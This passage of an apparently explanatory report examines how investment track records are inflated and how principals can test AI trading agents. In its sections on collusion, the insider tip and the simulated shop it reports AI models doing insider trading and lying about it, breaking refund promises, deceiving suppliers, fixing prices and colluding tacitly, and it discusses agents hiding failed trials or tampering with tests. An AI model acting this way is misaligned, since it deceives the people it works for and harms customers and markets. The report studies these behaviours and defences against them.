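Hedge funds later showed the same pattern. *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2013) matched hedge fund companies' quarterly holdings from 2000 to 2010 with stock prices. The 25% of stocks with the most hedge fund ownership gained an abnormal 0.30% on the last day of the quarter and lost 0.25% the next day. About half the rise came in the last 20 minutes of trading and disappeared in the first 10 minutes of the next day. The effect was stronger among hedge fund companies with few holdings, where pushing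 up one stock raises the value of the whole portfolio more. Ben-David and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to notice, because the fund reports its holdings and their market prices correctly.

*Do hedge funds still manipulate stock prices?* (2025) confirms the pattern for those years but finds no evidence of it from 2011 to 2019. By then, investors no longer sent more money to funds whose portfolios did well at the end of the quarter. SEC lawsuits and press coverage of hedge fund fraud also seem to have discouraged manipulation. In 2014, for example, the SEC charged the owner and an employee of the hedge fund firm Archer Advisors with conspiring to manipulate the price of the firm's largest holding, according to Seven Pillars Institute's *Financial Ethics 101*.

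### Averages and impact charges

The simplest defence is to value holdings at an average price. If 100,000 shares trade on the last day, all at $10 except the 5,000 the agent buys, the average price that day is $10.005. The purchase adds about $5,000 to the recorded value of the holding instead of $200,000. An average over 20 days is even harder to move by trading at the end of the period, since a one-day rise of 2% raises it by only 0.1%.

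But an average also delays the effect of real news on the score. If the company loses a big customer on the last day and its shares fall 30%, the 20-day average falls by only 1.5%, and the agent's holding is scored at $9.85 million when it would sell for at most $7 million. A principal could instead use the price at a random moment in the last few days and reveal the moment afterwards. This doesn't systematically lag behind the market, but it makes the score noisier, and an agent with enough money could still hold the price up for the whole period.

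The principal can also charge the agent for its own effect on the price. In the example, the principal would estimate that the late purchase raised the price by 2% and subtract $200,000. Nobody can observe what the price would have been without the purchase, so the charge depends on a model. A stricter rule values the whole holding at what it would fetch in a quick sale. Pushing up the price of a thinly traded stock then gains the agent little, because a million shares would be very hard to sell. However, the rule also penalizes an agent with good reasons to hold a small company's stock for ten years.

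Carhart and colleagues suggest requiring funds to disclose their trades on the last day of each quarter. A principal with a complete log of an agent's orders already has this information, and can easily check it for late purchases of shares the agent already owned. But someone else may place the orders. RT Capital Management paid C$3.08 million to settle a pumping case in which Canadian regulators suspected its managers of placing such orders through outside accounts. Similarly, if a company runs many AI agents, one could buy what another holds, so the log would have to cover all of them.

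### Smoothed returns

Many assets have no daily market price. The owner of an office building or a private company has to estimate its value, and estimates tend to follow the last one. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, describe the reported return as a weighted average of recent true returns:

reported return in month t = θ₀Rₜ + θ₁Rₜ₋₁ + … + θₖRₜ₋ₖ

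The weights θ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so smoothing doesn't change the long-run average return. If the true returns are independent, smoothing multiplies the standard deviation by √(θ₀² + θ₁² + … + θₖ²) and divides the Sharpe ratio by the same number, which is less than 1 unless one weight equals 1.

Suppose a fund's true excess return over the risk-free rate averages 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 3%, so its annualised Sharpe ratio is 0.58. If the manager spreads each month's return equally over three months of reported returns, the reported standard deviation falls to 1.73% and the ratio rises to 1.00. Regressing the reported returns on the same month's index return also gives only a third of the fund's true beta.

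Smoothing makes consecutive reported returns correlated, because each one overlaps with the one before. In this example, the correlation between one month's reported return and the next is 0.67, whereas for easily traded assets it is usually close to zero. Getmansky and colleagues used such correlations to estimate the weights for 908 hedge funds and to correct their Sharpe ratios. They could not tell from the correlations alone whether a manager smoothed deliberately, because assets that rarely trade produce the same pattern even when everyone is honest.

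Measuring returns over longer periods removes most of the effect. With annual returns, the same fund's standard deviation would be only about 4% too low, instead of 42%. But the principal then has one observation a year instead of twelve. Longer periods also let an agent that sells options raise its Sharpe ratio further, so a principal who worries about both problems has to compromise or use separate checks. Adding the index returns of earlier months to the regression and summing the coefficients helps correct the estimate of beta.

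### Missing small losses

Managers who value their own assets can also report a small loss as a small gain. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, pooled monthly hedge fund returns and found far more small gains than small losses. According to Vanderbilt University's *Hedge fund study reveals distorted reporting* (2008), the data contained over 215,000 returns from more than 4,200 funds between 1994 and 2005, and nearly 10% were distorted.

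The gap disappeared in the three months before an audit, and also when Bollen and Pool combined returns over two months. That is what we would expect if managers were overstating one month's return at the expense of the next month's. A fund that loses 0.5% but reports a gain of 0.1% must later report about 0.6 percentage points less than it earns, unless it keeps overstating its assets.

Fees can produce a similar gap without any false report. Suppose a fund charges 20% of gains, and 100 monthly returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. After the fee, all 100 lie between 0 and 0.8%. If another 100 returns are spread evenly between −1% and 0, only 80 of them lie between −0.8% and 0, because the fee doesn't apply to losses. In *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?*, Jorion and Schwarz showed that funds without such fees had no gap at zero until they subtracted hypothetical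 fees from the returns. For hedge funds that mostly buy and short stocks, the gap vanished when they used returns before fees. For funds with less liquid assets, it only shrank.

In *Discontinuities in Returns*, Chan (2021) found a different cause in confidential data on 12,412 quarterly returns from Australian pension funds. The data separated cash income, such as dividends and rent, from changes in asset values. If managers were inflating valuations, the gap should appear in the value changes, but these followed a smooth bell shape. The gap appeared only after Chan added the income. Shares that had fallen in price paid more income on average, which lifted many funds from just below zero to just above it. US listed shares showed the same gap, although no manager sets their prices.

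These results make the 10% figure hard to defend as an estimate of misreporting, but they don't show that hedge funds report honestly. The pension funds Chan studied held mostly stocks and bonds with market prices, so their managers had less freedom in valuing them. Funds also charge fees in the months before an audit, so fees don't readily explain why the gap was absent then. And Ben-David and colleagues found a larger gap among hedge fund companies whose stock holdings jumped most at the end of the quarter. A principal can reasonably use a shortage of small losses to decide whose valuations to check, but should first remove fees and cash income from the returns.

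Managers can also delay reporting some of their returns. CFA Institute (2012) summarises research in which hedge funds under-reported returns early in the year to build a reserve in case the year ended badly, then added whatever was left to their December returns.

### Gains that nobody has cashed in

Private equity funds buy companies that don't trade on an exchange, and report estimated values for years before they sell. *How Fair are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?* finds that these estimates are usually cautious. The study covered 761 funds that the California pension fund CalPERS had invested in since 1990, and the interim valuations were on average 35% below what the funds later paid out, according to Fortune's *Private equity's fundraising spin* (2013). But valuations were inflated while managers were raising money for their next fund, and gradually came back down after that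 fund closed. The returns that investors saw while deciding whether to invest were poor predictors of the final result.

More recent research also finds predictable errors in managers' estimates. Fernández Tamayo, Braun and colleagues (2025) collected more than 25,000 reports on individual deals for *Would I lie to you?*, which describes systematic biases from smoothing. In *Interim Valuations, Predictability, and Outcomes in Private Equity*, Ercan, Kaplan and Strebulaev found that US investments with higher reported values tended to have lower later returns. So did investments whose valuations had often stayed unchanged or been cut, particularly in funds that buy whole companies. A principal can therefore discount a high or stale valuation without knowing anything else about the company.

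Evergreen funds, a newer type of fund that has no end date and keeps accepting new money, can record a gain on the day they buy an asset. Many of them buy stakes in older private funds from investors who want to leave. Campbell Lutyens' *1H 2026 Secondary Market Full Report* (2026) puts the typical discount on these sales at 13%. *The Gilded Age Circus is Back in Town* explains that a US accounting rule from 2009 lets the buyer immediately record the stake at the older fund's stated value instead of the price it paid. A stake with a stated value of $100 that costs $87 therefore produces a gain of about 15% in one day.

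The fund gets this gain only once per stake, so it has to keep buying to keep up its returns. Suppose a fund with $100 million receives another $20 million each quarter and spends it this way. In the first quarter, it reports a return of 2.5% even if none of its investments improve. Some of this return may be real, because sellers in a hurry accept low prices. But a critic in Institutional Investor's *The little known secret to the success of secondaries* argues that if the best bid for a stake is 85% of its stated value, the other holders should value their stakes at 85% too.

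Financial Investigator's *EDHEC* (2026) reports on research that found more than 70% of the gains made by SEC-registered evergreen funds since 2021 were still unrealised, meaning the funds had not yet sold the assets. For newer funds, the share could exceed 90%. Managers charge their yearly fee on the estimated value, so they earn more when the estimate is higher.

Scoring only realised cash would prevent this, but the principal might have to wait a long time. According to PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Global Private Market Fundraising Report* (2026), funds that were at least seven years old still held almost $5 trillion in December 2025, or 39% of the value of all private funds. Such a wait is far too long for training an AI agent, or even for deciding whether to keep using one. The agent can also sell its winners and keep its losers, which makes its cash record look excellent until the end. One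 compromise is to reward estimated gains provisionally and correct the reward after each sale, provided the agent or its owner can pay back the difference.

If a third party values the assets, the agent no longer makes the estimate itself. But each valuation costs money, and the valuer usually has to rely on the agent for information. Outside checks do seem to influence managers, judging by Bollen and Pool's findings before audits, but the gap returned at other times. Unannounced checks would make it harder for an agent to behave well only when it expects a check.

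The principal should also collect the data itself. A broker or custodian can report cash, holdings and trades directly to the program that calculates the score, and the agent does not need to be able to change that program or its inputs. Integral's investors received overstated figures because they relied on statements from the firm they were judging. The same separation protects against AI agents that tamper with their own tests. Separation is harder when record-keeping is part of the agent's job. If an agent running a warehouse enters its own stock counts, someone else has to count the stock occasionally.

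### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Accurate records don't help when the agent makes a real profit by means the principal wouldn't accept. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several traders have private information about an asset. If they compete, each trades heavily on what it knows, the price soon reflects that information, and little profit remains. If they all trade less, the price moves less and they earn more together. Each could then earn more still by secretly trading heavily while the others hold back.

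Simple reinforcement-learning algorithms did the trading. Each algorithm estimated how profitable each possible action was and updated its estimates from experience. The algorithms could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they learned to earn more than traders competing with each other would.

They did so in two ways, depending on the market. When prices revealed enough about the others' behaviour, the algorithms learned to punish heavy trading. They traded cautiously until an unusual price suggested that one of them had traded heavily, then all traded heavily for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. When random trades by other investors hid the algorithms' behaviour, a flaw in learning kept them trading cautiously. Suppose heavy trading earns 2 on average but varies widely, while cautious trading reliably earns 1. After a few bad results, an algorithm may estimate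 that heavy trading earns less than 1 and stop trying it, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If all the algorithms make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and their profits rise.

These profits don't come from market exposure, so subtracting the market return from the score doesn't remove them, and they look like alpha. Other investors lose out because prices become less informative, while a principal who runs several of the algorithms sees only good results. The experiment used a stylised market and much simpler programs than today's language models, so it shows what can happen, but not how common it is.

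Under US competition law, collusion generally requires an agreement between competitors, and here there was none. A principal can test its agents together in a simulated market and compare their profits with the competitive level, which would detect both mechanisms. The comparison requires a model of competition, and outside a simulation nobody knows the competitive level of profit exactly. Forbidding agents to react to one another's trades would stop the punishments but not the shared mistake. It would also prevent the agents from using legitimate information in prices.

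### A language model with an insider tip

In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) gave GPT-4 the role of a trader at a simulated investment firm. The model's manager wrote that the company was struggling and needed a better quarter, and the model searched for promising trades without success. A colleague then told it about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it bought the shares in roughly three-quarters of the runs. When it reported the trade to its manager, it usually gave a different reason for buying.

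GPT-4 is long out of date, and the scenario was built to create pressure, but later tests found the problem in other models too. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues asked several language models to play the head of a financial company who could use customers' money to repay the company's debts. The models differed widely in how often they misused the money. Higher expected profits and weaker regulation generally made misuse more likely, as economic theory predicts, but the size of these effects varied between models.

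In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used the insider-trading scenario with a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a simple detector on the model's internal activity. It caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers across their tests, at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats. They still didn't consider it a robust defence. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

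### Profit in a simulated shop

Andon Labs tests how well language models run a small business. In its original test, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It orders goods by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. At the time, agents mainly struggled to run the business competently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, more than a human who tried the same task, but every model had runs in which it forgot orders or misread delivery dates and the business collapsed.

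Better models revealed a different problem, which is that an agent can raise its true balance through deception and collusion. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year with about $8,000 on average in a later version of the test. It raised its balance partly by promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay it, by lying to suppliers to get lower prices and, in a variant with competing machines, by persuading its rivals to fix prices. The instructions told the agent to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and there were signs that it knew it was in a simulation, so the report is better evidence about the metric than about how the model would treat real customers.

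The principal can include some of the harm in the score. If customers send their complaints to the principal, it can deduct the refunds the agent owes, plus a penalty for making customers ask twice. This works less well for violations that are hard to detect. Suppose an illegal trade earns $100,000 and the principal discovers 5% of such trades. The penalty must exceed $2 million to make the trade unprofitable on average, and an agent that underestimates the chance of discovery will trade anyway.

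A limit outside the score doesn't depend on the agent's estimate. A separate program can reject any order for shares in a company the firm has inside information about, however profitable the trade would be. It will also reject some legitimate trades, and it stops only the violations that somebody thought to list. A ban on certain shares would not have prevented the price-fixing in the vending test, because the agent arranged that by email. To prevent it, the principal would have had to check the agent's messages before they were sent, which takes time and removes some of the independence that made the agent useful.

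## How much a track record proves

A good record can be poor evidence of skill even if it is accurate and the agent broke no rules to get it. The agent may have known in advance what would happen in the test period. Someone may have picked the record as the best of many attempts, or the agent may have been lucky.

### Models that have read about the test period

A language model learns from text written before its training cutoff, so if a backtest covers earlier years, that text may include what happened in them. This is the most common form of look-ahead leakage, in which information about the test period reaches the agent before or during the test.

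Wang tested how much GPT-5.6 Luna remembered by asking it how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 a random one. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is not significantly different from zero. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes research in which models recalled exact index levels and returns from before their cutoff, but none from after it.

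*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o over two six-month periods, one before the model's October 2023 training cutoff and one after. The market rose by about the same amount in both (13.8% in the 2021 period and 13.4% in the 2024 period), but in the later one the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their returns 50% to 72% lower. Part of the drop could be chance, because the periods were short and all five agents traded the same stocks. In a second experiment, the researchers changed what the agents saw, for example by removing major events or replacing prices with random ones, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. The model's memory of past markets would explain this, but so would a fixed habit of buying well-known stocks.

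Reported returns also shrink when agents are tested over longer periods. The agent FinMem had a reported return of 61.8% on Tesla shares from October 2022 to April 2023, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.68. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* repeated the test with GPT-4o and got a return of 5.3% and a ratio of 0.40. It then tested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024, using stocks drawn at random from historical lists that included companies that later failed. FinMem lost 0.1% a year and FinAgent gained 4.5%, while buying and holding the same stocks gained 6.7%. The models had probably read about most of those years in training, which could only have helped the agents. The original results seem to have depended mainly on a few famous stocks and a favourable half-year.

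### Hiding names and dates

A principal can avoid the problem by testing an agent only on data after its training cutoff. But that leaves a short record, and newer models usually have even shorter ones because their cutoffs are later. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues instead removed the details that let a model recognise the past. They replaced the names of Chinese stocks with labels such as "asset_0006" and the dates with day numbers, but left returns and other price statistics unchanged.

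When Zhu and colleagues showed real stock codes to the model they studied most closely, it gave reasons that it could not have taken from price data. It called one company a "liquor leader" and mentioned the exact day when another had risen by the daily limit. When they hid the codes, it cited only rankings, volatility and recent returns. To test the masking, they asked ten models to identify 200 masked examples. The best model included the right stock among five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model identified both the stock and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases.

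Masking changed the model's returns much less than its reasons. Its median return over short test periods was −2.1% with real names and −1.8% without them, which suggests that recognising a company doesn't always help a model trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an earlier case in which GPT-3.5 judged news headlines and earned more when the researchers removed the company names. Its general opinion of a company had apparently distracted it from the news.

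Zhu and colleagues then ran ten models over the period from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. The table shows each model's median return over several runs and its average return from choosing stocks, after subtracting what the market and styles of stock earned.

| Model | Total return | Part from stock selection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | −14.9 |
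| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | −7.4 |
| CSI 300 index, for comparison | +36.9% | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8 |

Five models beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from its choice of stocks, and that gain is too small to matter. The four lowest-ranked models traded far more than most of the others, turning over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year, compared with 14 for GPT-5.5. Trading costs may therefore explain part of their losses.

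Some tests use invented markets. *FORESIGHT-9* (2026) extends real data up to 15 July 2026 with nine made-up scenarios for stock indexes, commodities, cryptocurrencies and bond yields. No model can have read about these scenarios beforehand. They are useful for seeing how an agent behaves under stress, but a high return shows only that the agent's decisions suited the invented scenarios.

### Leaks in the test itself

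The way a backtest combines its data can also give an agent information from the future. US stock markets close at 16:00, and companies often publish results a few minutes later. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by date lets an agent read the 16:05 headline and trade at the 16:00 price. On 2026 data, Wang tested a simple rule of buying a stock for a day after good news about profits or the outlook and betting against it after bad news. With headlines and prices matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When it traded only after a headline's publication, at the next opening price, it lost 0.07%.

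Wang checks for such leaks by replaying an agent's recorded answers in a copy of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. If the information shown to the agent up to that day changes, some of it must have come from the future. When the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions, the check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but when they were fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

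An agent can also leak data to itself when it builds a forecasting model and tests it on days it held back. If the model forecasts returns over the next 20 trading days, the returns starting on Monday and Tuesday share 19 days. An agent that picks its validation days at random may train on Monday's return and validate on Tuesday's, so the training data already contains most of the answer.

This happened in tests by Everesteer, described in EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026). Agents had to predict how futures contracts would rank by volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 days, and their score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order. In 26 of 28 runs with random validation days, the agent's own validation score was more than 0.2 higher than its score on a private test. That is a very large error for this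 kind of forecast. In Wang's data, for example, unusual trading volume had a rank correlation of 0.015 with the next week's returns.

When the validation days came after the training days, the problem disappeared. Over 115 such runs, the median validation score was 0.009 below the private score. When the instructions also required a gap between the groups of days, no run's validation score exceeded its private score by more than 0.049. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), which appears to be the study behind these results, hid the dates and contract names from the agents, so hiding those details doesn't prevent this leak.

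A careless split can inflate the score as much as a deliberate one, so the agents in these tests did not need to intend any deception. But an agent that learns to maximise its own validation score has a reason to prefer a split by random days. The principal should therefore choose the split and keep the final test data where the agent can't see it.

### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose an AI agent backtests 1,000 strategies whose true Sharpe ratios are all zero. Some will still have good records by luck. The agent can run this many backtests in a short time and report only the best result, so the principal needs to know how good the best record among that many worthless strategies usually looks.

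If N strategies are independent, the expected Sharpe ratio of the best one is approximately

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

where V is the variance of the measured Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability q. For a worthless strategy, √V is about 1 divided by the square root of the record's length in years. The formula then gives these annual Sharpe ratios:

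| Strategies tried | Expected best with 1 year of data | Expected best with 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, compares a strategy with this expected best instead of with zero. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives the formula:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1) / 4 × SR²)]

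Here SR is the measured ratio per period, T is the number of periods, γ₃ is the skewness and γ₄ is the kurtosis. Φ turns the result into a probability.

An annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over five years of normally distributed daily returns is about 4.5 standard errors above zero, which is overwhelming evidence if only one strategy was tried. But if the strategy is the best of 1,000, its ratio is only 1.2 standard errors above 1.46, the expected best ratio among 1,000 worthless strategies. Its deflated Sharpe ratio is 89%, below the usual threshold of 95%. The strategy would have needed a ratio of about 2.2 to reach that threshold.

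Published examples often fail this test. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tried 901 ways of trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 42%. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* recorded 545 trials before evaluating its main strategies on 139 days. Its hurdle was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, and none of its portfolios came close.

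Tries are hard to count correctly because many of them may be similar. A thousand slightly different versions of one strategy will have nearly the same returns, so they offer far fewer chances to get lucky than a thousand unrelated strategies. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 trials by similarity and counted them as 9 independent ones. That gave a hurdle of 0.11 a month, and the observed ratio of 0.09 fell short. With the same variance, 2,304 independent trials would have put the hurdle at about 0.25. Grouping involves judgement, so a developer who wants a result to pass can choose a grouping that counts fewer independent trials and lowers the hurdle.

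An undercount is the more serious danger with an AI agent, because the agent may discard hundreds of failures without mentioning them. The system in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) avoids this by automatically recording every strategy the search evaluates and calculating N and V from that record. The record should be outside the agent's control and include the developer's own attempts. If a developer tries 50 prompts and the agent tests 200 strategies with each, the total is 10,000 tries.

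Another method estimates the probability of backtest overfitting. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) explains that a search has overfitted when the strategy that did best in the selection data is expected to rank below average in new data. A researcher can cut the record into 16 blocks, select the best strategy on 8 of them, and check its rank on the other 8. The probability of overfitting is the share of the 12,870 possible splits in which the selected strategy ranks in the bottom half. If all the strategies are worthless, it will be about 50%. The method assesses a choice among several strategies, so it can't assess a single one.

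A longer record reduces the problem. With 1,000 worthless strategies, a backtest needs about 10.6 years of data (3.26²) to keep the expected annual Sharpe ratio of the best one below 1. The principal can also fix the strategy and the test before looking at the results. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) did this for general-purpose forecasting models and used final test data from after every model's release. In 160 comparisons, no model did better than a forecast of no change.

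These corrections don't account for errors in the simulator. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction for repeated tries and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio when another program runs the same backtest.

### Sixteen years for a Sharpe ratio of 0.5

Even a single strategy, chosen in advance and tested on data nobody has seen, needs a long record. The t-statistic of its average excess return is roughly

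t = annual Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, about that of a stock index over the long run, needs (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. With a true ratio of 1 it needs four years, and with a ratio of 2 it needs one.

After 16 years, luck will still leave the agent's t-statistic below 2 about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching 2, it needs about 32 years. A stricter standard takes even longer. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years for 99.9% confidence that its returns aren't noise.

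Measuring returns more often doesn't shorten the track record needed. Daily data contain about 21 times as many returns as monthly data, but the average daily return is so small relative to its standard deviation that the t-statistic stays the same. A year of daily returns leaves the Sharpe ratio very uncertain. Among 26 leaderboard entries that Wang examined, the median 95% interval was 3.9 wide. An agent with a measured ratio of 1.5 could therefore have a true ratio between about −0.5 and 3.5.

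More trades strengthen a track record only if they are separate bets. If an agent buys ten technology stocks on the same morning, one piece of bad news can push all ten down. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* found that treating every position as independent made error margins about 2.5 times too narrow, so the positions provided about one-sixth as much evidence as the same number of independent ones would have. It also found that moving an agent's schedule by 15 minutes could turn a loss into a gain.

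The formula also assumes that the future will resemble the record. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes a test by Steven Edwards in which a language model chose stocks in the roles of 100 different investors. The test used only data from after the model's training cutoff, and the portfolio had a statistically significant alpha of 9.65% a year. But the roles mostly agreed on large technology companies, which happened to rise sharply during an AI boom, and a single neutral prompt produced 92% of the same choices. The portfolio was in effect a single bet on those companies, and a t-statistic can't show whether that bet will pay off again.

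### The compound alpha test

A t-test can also fail completely if an agent hides a rare, large loss, because a record without the loss looks very steady. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) presents a three-step test that still works in this case.

1. In every period, subtract the return from market exposure from the fund's excess return over the risk-free rate, using one beta for the whole record. Call what remains in period t Aₜ.
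2. Calculate what one dollar would have become at these adjusted returns: C = (1 + A₁) × (1 + A₂) × … × (1 + A_T).
3. Accept that the fund has skill, at a significance level p, only if C is at least 1/p.

At the usual 5% level, the dollar has to grow to $20. If a fund has no skill, the expected value of C is at most $1, so by Markov's inequality the fund reaches $20 at most 5% of the time. If it did so more often, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 to the average, and the other cases couldn't offset them because C is never negative. This argument doesn't require returns to be independent, follow a bell curve or keep the same volatility.

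Foster and colleagues show the difference with a made-up fund whose manager has no skill. The manager gains an extra 0.33% a month by selling options that will eventually bankrupt the fund, and adds random variation to make the returns look natural. After 25 years without a crash, a t-test finds an alpha of about 4% a year and almost no chance that it is luck. But one dollar has grown only to 1.0033³⁰⁰ = $2.69, so the compound alpha test gives a p-value of 0.37, which is no evidence of skill.

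The principal has to set the end date in advance. Foster and colleagues describe a fund that held twice its money in the market from 1926 to mid-1968 and then bet the same amount against the market until 2010. Its beta over the whole period was zero, so adjusting for beta subtracted nothing. By 1968 its value had grown 226-fold. Anyone who used the highest value instead of the final one would have calculated a p-value of 0.0044 for a fund with no skill.

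A fund that beats the market by 10% every year needs about 31 years to reach twenty-fold growth relative to it, and one that beats it by 4% needs about 76. But a test based only on returns can't set a much lower threshold. Foster and Young's theorem shows that a mimic without skill can grow its money X-fold relative to a benchmark with probability 1/X, the highest probability that the Markov inequality allows for any unskilled fund. If the principal accepted tenfold growth as proof at the 5% level, mimics would pass 10% of the time.

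### Berkshire Hathaway

Foster and colleagues applied their compound alpha test to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, from November 1976 to December 2010. Berkshire's beta was 0.67, and its adjusted return averaged 1.27% a month. A t-test on the adjusted returns gives a p-value of 0.00005. One dollar compounded at those returns would have grown to $79, so the compound alpha test gives a p-value of 1/79, or about 0.013.

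The test can detect skill sooner when applied to an imaginary investor who borrows to hold more of the fund. With leverage of three, one dollar in Berkshire would have become $2,722. Choosing the best leverage after seeing the returns would be another form of repeated tries, so Foster and colleagues divided the dollar equally among leverage levels from one to five. The average final value was $1,057, which gives a p-value of 0.00095.

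The leveraged test is consistent with the limit set by mimics because it uses information besides the returns. An investor with leverage of five loses everything if the fund falls 20%, so the calculation subtracts the cost of options that insure against such a fall. Options on Berkshire shares were cheap, which means other investors thought a sudden collapse was unlikely. Foster and colleagues could not apply the leveraged test to their main fabricated fund because nobody could insure it.

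However, they picked Berkshire because of its famous record. If it was the best of 500 stocks, the p-value has to be multiplied by 500 (the Bonferroni correction), which gives 0.475. By this standard, the record is not evidence of skill. The t-test's p-value would still be significant after the same correction, at 0.025, so the conclusion depends on whether the principal will assume that no hidden crash was possible.

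The figure of 0.475 is an upper limit on how often at least one of 500 companies without skill would do as well as Berkshire, not the probability that Buffett was lucky. The test also ignores everything investors know about Berkshire apart from its returns, such as which companies it owns.

A test that protects against every kind of hidden loss will sometimes miss real skill. If returns follow the standard lognormal model and the test uses the best leverage, the t-statistic has to reach √(2 × ln(1/p)) to pass at significance level p. At the 5% level that is 2.45, compared with 1.64 for an ordinary one-sided test. An agent that earns half a standard deviation of alpha a year needs about 24 years for an even chance of passing, instead of 11. Foster and colleagues calculate that at the 1% level, the chance of passing is at most 30 percentage points lower than with a t-test. This gap gets smaller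 at stricter levels.

A principal who knows what the agent holds may not need such a strict test. Chen and Pu's portfolio, chosen by a language model, had an alpha with a t-statistic of 2.46. Its adjusted value grew by a factor of roughly 1.4 in nine months, so the unleveraged compound alpha test would give a p-value of about 0.7. But the portfolio held 20 large US stocks in equal amounts and sold no options, so a hidden risk of total loss is unlikely. A t-test is more reasonable for such a portfolio, though it still doesn't correct for repeated tries.

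### Two seasons of Alpha Arena

Live contests between AI models avoid look-ahead leakage, because the models can't have read about events that haven't happened yet. But a live market adds only one day of data per day, so the contests are usually short.

The first season of Alpha Arena ran from 17 October to 3 November 2025. According to the blog techntrek (2025), the six models traded contracts on Bitcoin, Ethereum, Solana, BNB, Dogecoin and Ripple. ForkLog ranks Qwen3 Max first, with $12,231 from a starting $10,000, followed by DeepSeek ($10,489), Claude Sonnet 4.5 ($5,799), Gemini 2.5 Pro ($5,445), Grok ($4,208) and GPT-5. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives the same figures for the top two but different ones for the rest, and puts Grok ahead of Gemini. The two outlets may have read the scoreboard at different times, in which case the ranking changed within hours.

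Seventeen days is 0.047 years, so the annual Sharpe ratio from such a contest has a standard error of about 4.6. Before trading costs, a trader with a true ratio of 1 would make money 59% of the time, and a trader with no skill 50% of the time. The expected best ratio among six unskilled traders would be about 5.9. The winner gained 22%, which gives a p-value of 1/1.22 = 0.82 in an unleveraged compound alpha test. That is before correcting for picking the best of six models or subtracting any market return.

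The result remains weak evidence despite the number of trades. Benzinga reports that Gemini made 238 trades and Claude 38. Cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so many of Gemini's trades were probably versions of the same few bets.

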